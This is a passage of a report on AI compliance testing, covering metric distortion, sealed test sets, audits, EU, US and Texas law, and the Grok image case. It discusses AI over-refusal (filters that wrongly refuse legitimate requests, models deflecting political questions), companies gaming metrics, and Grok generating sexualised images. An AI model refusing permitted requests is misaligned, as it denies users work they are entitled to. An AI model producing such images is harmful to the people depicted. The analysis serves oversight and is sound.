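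Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more favourable view of privacy staff. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* reports their interviews with American chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders. *The Modern Privacy Function* describes how they extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and Britain, with almost 100 interviews in all. Privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States. These countries have very different laws, but both had more ambiguous rules, according to a summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's book, *Privacy on the Ground*. Companies in more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended towards compliance processes instead of building privacy into their work.

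The two bodies of research differ partly because the researchers studied different people and asked different questions. Bamberger and Mulligan began with admired privacy officers, so they probably saw some of the best programmes. They also interviewed engineers at the same companies, as they told the privacy scholar Solove. They focused mainly on how much authority privacy officers had and how they used it, while Waldman wanted to know whether that authority changed the products. A privacy officer can have a large budget and a senior position while engineers ship features the officer never examined. Both bodies of research relied mainly on interviews, which cannot show how many privacy violations either kind of programme prevented.

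However, both found problems with checklists. Waldman found staff ticking boxes, and Bamberger and Mulligan found the weakest practice where detailed rules had turned privacy into a process. This is a problem for anyone turning an absolute mandate into a specification, because a good specification is a detailed rule. A company can limit the damage by making someone responsible for the original duty and giving them the power to stop a release even if it has passed its test.

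There is much less evidence on AI compliance teams. Lai and colleagues, for example, did not check whether organisations' preparations for the EU's AI Act had changed any system. Until researchers spend time inside such teams, the findings from privacy are only a reasonable warning.

### A procedure for detecting the distortion

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats some distortion as unavoidable, so a team should plan to look for it. Five checks are worth building into the specification, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

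**Each limit needs a matching limit on the opposite error.** For violations, the opposite error is over-refusal or over-removal. Suppose a chatbot receives ten million legitimate requests a day, and a new filter cuts its violations from 20,000 a day to 10,000 but raises wrongful refusals from 1% to 3%. The filter prevents 10,000 violations a day but adds 200,000 wrongful refusals, and a team that tracked only violations would record it as a success.

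There is good evidence that an unpaired limit causes trouble, but weaker evidence that adding a second limit solves the problem. Meta hit its targets for balancing the audiences of housing ads, but the ads reached fewer people, and no target covered reach. China caps refusals, yet Chinese models still deflected 23% of political questions in one study, so the second limit has to count evasive answers as well as open refusals. Manheim and Garrabrant also note that a system with several metrics behaves much like a system with one, so a team that blocks the easiest way to cheat with a second limit still has to watch for the next easiest.

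It helps to keep a **sealed test set**, a set of questions that the developers never see. Someone outside the development team holds it and uses it once, on the version the developers have already chosen. In the example of ten equally unsafe chatbots, the winner's score averages 0.4% on the original prompts but 1% on fresh ones. The gap measures how much selection made the winner look safer than it is.

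The sealed set should be larger than the one used for development. On 500 fresh prompts, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would pass a 0.5% limit 12% of the time. On 5,000, it would pass less than 0.1% of the time. The set also becomes less reliable each time a team fails, makes changes and tries again, because the team is then tuning the system to that set. The questions must come from wherever the system will be used, since a sealed sample from Suffolk County would not have revealed the 31-point gap outside it.

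Black and colleagues also recommend that teams register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. This advice follows closely from their results. Once outsiders know that a score is the best of 100, they can calculate how good it would look by luck alone.

**Outsiders can recompute the result from raw data.** This check has the best record in practice. In New York, the state Comptroller's auditors found many more potential problems in published hiring audits than city officials had found in the same documents. Outsiders need the raw data because a published ratio does not reveal what the company left out. They should ask for the records of applicants whose race is unknown, the answers the grader could not classify, and a list of the tools the company decided the rule did not cover. That list is the most direct way to detect whether the company has narrowed the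 rule's scope.

They should also vary the choices behind the calculation. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and reports all the results. If a hiring tool passes under 95 of 100 combinations, the pass is fairly solid. If it passes under only ten and the company published one of those, somebody should ask why the company chose that combination. Guidehouse did a little of this for Meta when it changed the cut-off for estimating users' race.

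Recomputing a metric cannot show that it was the right metric. Guidehouse confirmed Meta's figures, but researchers who were free to question the measure itself found gaps in it. A company needs outsiders who check its figures and outsiders who can question what it measures.

**Comparing test results with complaints and incidents can show which violations a test misses.** Suppose a chatbot's measured violation rate halves in six months, but the number of complaints per million answers stays the same. Reviewers check 200 of the complaints and confirm that 60 describe real violations. Of those 60, 45 are of a kind that the test doesn't cover. The test may be accurate about the other 15, but the improvement it recorded has little to do with most of the violations users report.

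This check is mostly advice, and complaints are easy to distort. The changes that cut hate speech complaints at Facebook would have looked like progress to anyone counting complaints. A team should therefore record every change to its complaint form and occasionally submit test complaints to see whether they arrive, as the Comptroller's auditors did by telephone in New York. Complaints also reveal little about harms that victims cannot see; a rejected job applicant, for example, rarely knows how the tool treated everyone else.

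**Each metric should have a review date.** This too is advice. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses case studies to argue against overemphasising metrics, but case studies cannot establish how often a team should review them. A team could sensibly let each metric expire on a fixed date unless a named person renews it, and review it earlier if the sealed test results or the complaints are inconsistent with it.

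At the review, people who did not write the specification judge a random sample of outputs against the original mandate, without seeing the scores. If they find 12 violations among 400 outputs that the metric passed, and the same exercise found three a year earlier, either the metric is drifting away from the construct or the two groups of reviewers judge differently. Relabelling some of the old sample would help to tell which. The reviewers should also take a separate sample from the best-scoring version, because large undetected errors in the metric are most likely there. If the team replaces the metric, it should run the old and new ones together for a while, so that it can tell whether a lower violation rate comes from a better system or a more lenient metric.

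## What passing the test proves to a regulator or court

A system can legitimately pass its test and still produce a violation, because the test's threshold allowed for some. The legal effect of passing then depends on the law behind the complaint. Passing can create a presumption that the company complied, support a defence of reasonable care, or give no protection. It can have more than one of these effects for the same violation, because a regulator and a victim may rely on different laws.

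### A presumption of conformity

EU product law offers a safe harbour based on technical standards. The European standards bodies write a standard at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes such companies as "automatically deemed compliant".

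The first standard to get this status under the AI Act was EN 18286, which took effect on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers only the quality management system that Article 17 requires, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything". A company could follow the standard perfectly and still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.4. The presumption would cover the company's procedures but not the tool's accuracy or training data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stress that standards are voluntary and that a company using one remains fully responsible for meeting the law.

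EN 18286 gives companies a presumption of conformity with a duty for high-risk AI systems that doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the standards were late. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

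The presumption will have limits even then. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the company to deal with the risk. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Openness matters because the companies that will rely on a standard can help to write it.

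### A defence of reasonable care

Under some laws, a company's liability for a violation depends on whether it was careful enough. The EU's ban on sexual-image generators works this way for general-purpose products. Good test results are evidence that the provider's safeguards were adequate. But the provider must also correct known misuse, so passing a test in March won't help much if someone reported a new way around the filter in June and the provider did nothing.

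Texas's AI law bans, among other things, developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Since January 2026, it has also given companies an explicit defence against liability for violations they discover through feedback from others or their own testing, including adversarial testing. The defence also covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially follows a recognised framework, such as the one from the standards agency NIST. This gives teams in Texas a legal reason to look for their own failures.

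Colorado's 2024 AI law would have offered broader protection by presuming that a company used reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination if it took listed steps, such as running a risk management programme and assessing its system's impact every year. Legislators delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that drops the presumption and concentrates on telling people about automated decisions. The new law is due to apply from January 2027. A company that had built its compliance programme around the presumption would still have a useful programme, but not the legal benefit it expected.

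### No protection at all

Under American employment law, a good overall score does not necessarily protect an employer from a discrimination claim. Connecticut used a written exam to choose candidates for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the higher promotion rate for Black candidates was no defence against claims by those who had failed the exam, because Title VII protects individuals. The state could still try to show that the exam was related to the job.

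The ruling still matters for an employer that uses software to screen applicants before interviews. If the employer measures the impact ratio only for final hiring decisions, passing the test does not protect it against a claim about the screening.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court will consider whether the product met safety requirements, but meeting them does not settle the case, so a presumption under the AI Act does not carry over to these cases. In many countries, the maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company could hardly use that defence for residual violations it had measured before release.

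### What an auditor attests

A company can also point to an outside auditor's opinion, but the opinion covers only what the auditor agreed to check. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that failed one duty out of dozens therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that failed half of them, and readers have to look at the individual conclusions to tell the two apart.

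A positive opinion means the auditor found, with reasonable but not absolute assurance, that the platform met its duties, such as assessing risks and handling notices. The platform may still carry unlawful content, and the opinion does not bind the Commission. After any other opinion, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company tests it and the auditor judges the quality of the evidence. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but Lam and colleagues prefer verification because it is more efficient and because auditors may judge their own tests too kindly. They work for an auditing firm, BABL AI, and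 so have an interest in the cheaper method. With verification, an auditor could approve a careful test that measures the wrong thing, unless the audit's criteria cover the choice of metric.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access, which means they can send the system any inputs they like and see its outputs. Auditors can then clearly attribute the results to the system, and the company doesn't have to reveal its code. But an auditor can't learn from such access what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice. To find out, the auditor needs documents, interviews or access to more of the system.

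Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test, in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. If the limit is a 1% violation rate and the auditor samples 1,000 random answers, an auditor who presumes compliance needs at least 16 violations to show otherwise with 95% confidence. A company presumed not to comply can prove compliance at the same confidence level only if there are four or fewer. With 5 to 15 violations, the result depends on the presumption. When an audit report lists only "no evidence of non-compliance", the company may therefore have been unable to prove compliance either.

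Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary safety commitments under an accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, and until then the auditors have no common standard to apply. Lam and colleagues argue that an audit needs public criteria clear enough for an auditor to say whether a company meets each one. If the January standards require only that a company have a safety team and written procedures, an auditor could confirm both without testing a model. Because the commitments are voluntary, a favourable audit creates no legal presumption, although a court might treat it as evidence of care.

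### What regulators examined in the Grok case

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the full set were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

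The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Both focused on X's risk assessment and safeguards, and used the images as evidence of what had gone wrong. Ofcom asked whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, taken appropriate steps to keep illegal content from British users, and removed that content quickly once it knew about it. The Commission asked whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features in the EU, and whether it had sent the Commission a report on them before the launch. In February, British and Irish data protection regulators opened separate inquiries into the use of personal data.

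The scandal first led X to restrict image generation to paying users. X then announced in mid-January that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open, which does not amount to a finding that X broke the law. The scandal also added to the pressure for the EU's ban on sexual-image generators, but the ban came too late to cover X's conduct in January, which falls under the older rules.

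Grok is an extreme case, since about 65% of the images were sexualised, so it is weak evidence of how regulators would treat a generator that produced one banned image in five million. A company with that record could defend its safeguards much more easily. But if it had never assessed the risk, its low violation rate would not excuse the omission, because the assessment is a separate duty.

Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, when AI is part of a very large platform, the "first point of entry" for judging it is the platform's risk assessment, safeguards and audit under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act itself.

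### The file a team should keep

When regulators ask how a company made its decisions, the company needs a record from when it made them. The example below is for a fictional image generator that falls under the EU's ban.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading of the duty | Reasonable and adequate safeguards against realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent; counsel's opinion of 3 September 2026 |
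| Metric | Share of generated images that break the ban, in a random sample |
| Rejected metrics and reasons | Requests blocked by the filter: ignores the images that get through. Complaints per million images: the people shown often don't know |
| Threshold and approver | Upper end of the 95% range no higher than 0.02%; approved by the chief executive on 1 October, with the safety lead's written objection attached |
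| Test results | Three violations in 60,000 images from a limited trial, or 0.005%; 95% range 0.001% to 0.015% |
| Known failures | The filter missed some requests that users split into several edits. Fixed on 9 November; no successes in 2,000 new attempts |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new model version, a violation by a method that the tests didn't cover, or final Commission guidelines on the ban |

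The rejected metrics and the dates help show that the team didn't choose its measure or threshold to suit the results. The safety lead's objection shows that the chief executive heard the case for a stricter limit, though it may look awkward. A regulator would probably be more suspicious if the objection surfaced later in an email.

The AI Act will make much of this file compulsory for high-risk systems. It requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, though smaller companies may use a simplified form.

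### Whether the file becomes evidence against its author

Some companies are reluctant to write down how many violations they expect, and they have some reason to be. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that the company had put off cheap repairs after weighing their cost against the injuries. In a later experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, almost 500 mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety measure before deciding against it. Mock jurors aren't a court, but these results suggest that a careful analysis can make a company look callous.

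Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that enforce equality law can also request a company's documentation through the market surveillance authority. Officials investigating discrimination might therefore see a record that an employer wrote to justify its accuracy threshold. However, authorities may use information from an AI Act case in a Digital Services Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

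Having no file is usually worse. Where the law requires documentation, not having it is a breach. Under the new liability directive, if a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. Test logs and engineers' messages will also still exist, but without the explanation that the file would have given. In Texas, a company that never tested its system would also lose the defence for violations that it discovers itself.

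Ford's records hurt it mainly because they showed that it knew of a danger and had put off a cheap repair. The riskiest entry in a compliance file is therefore a known failure that was recorded early and has no response listed. Each known failure needs a fix, a deadline, or a reason for accepting the risk and the name of the person who accepted it. Lawyers can keep their advice in a separate document, which may be confidential, but a company should assume that a court will see its test results.
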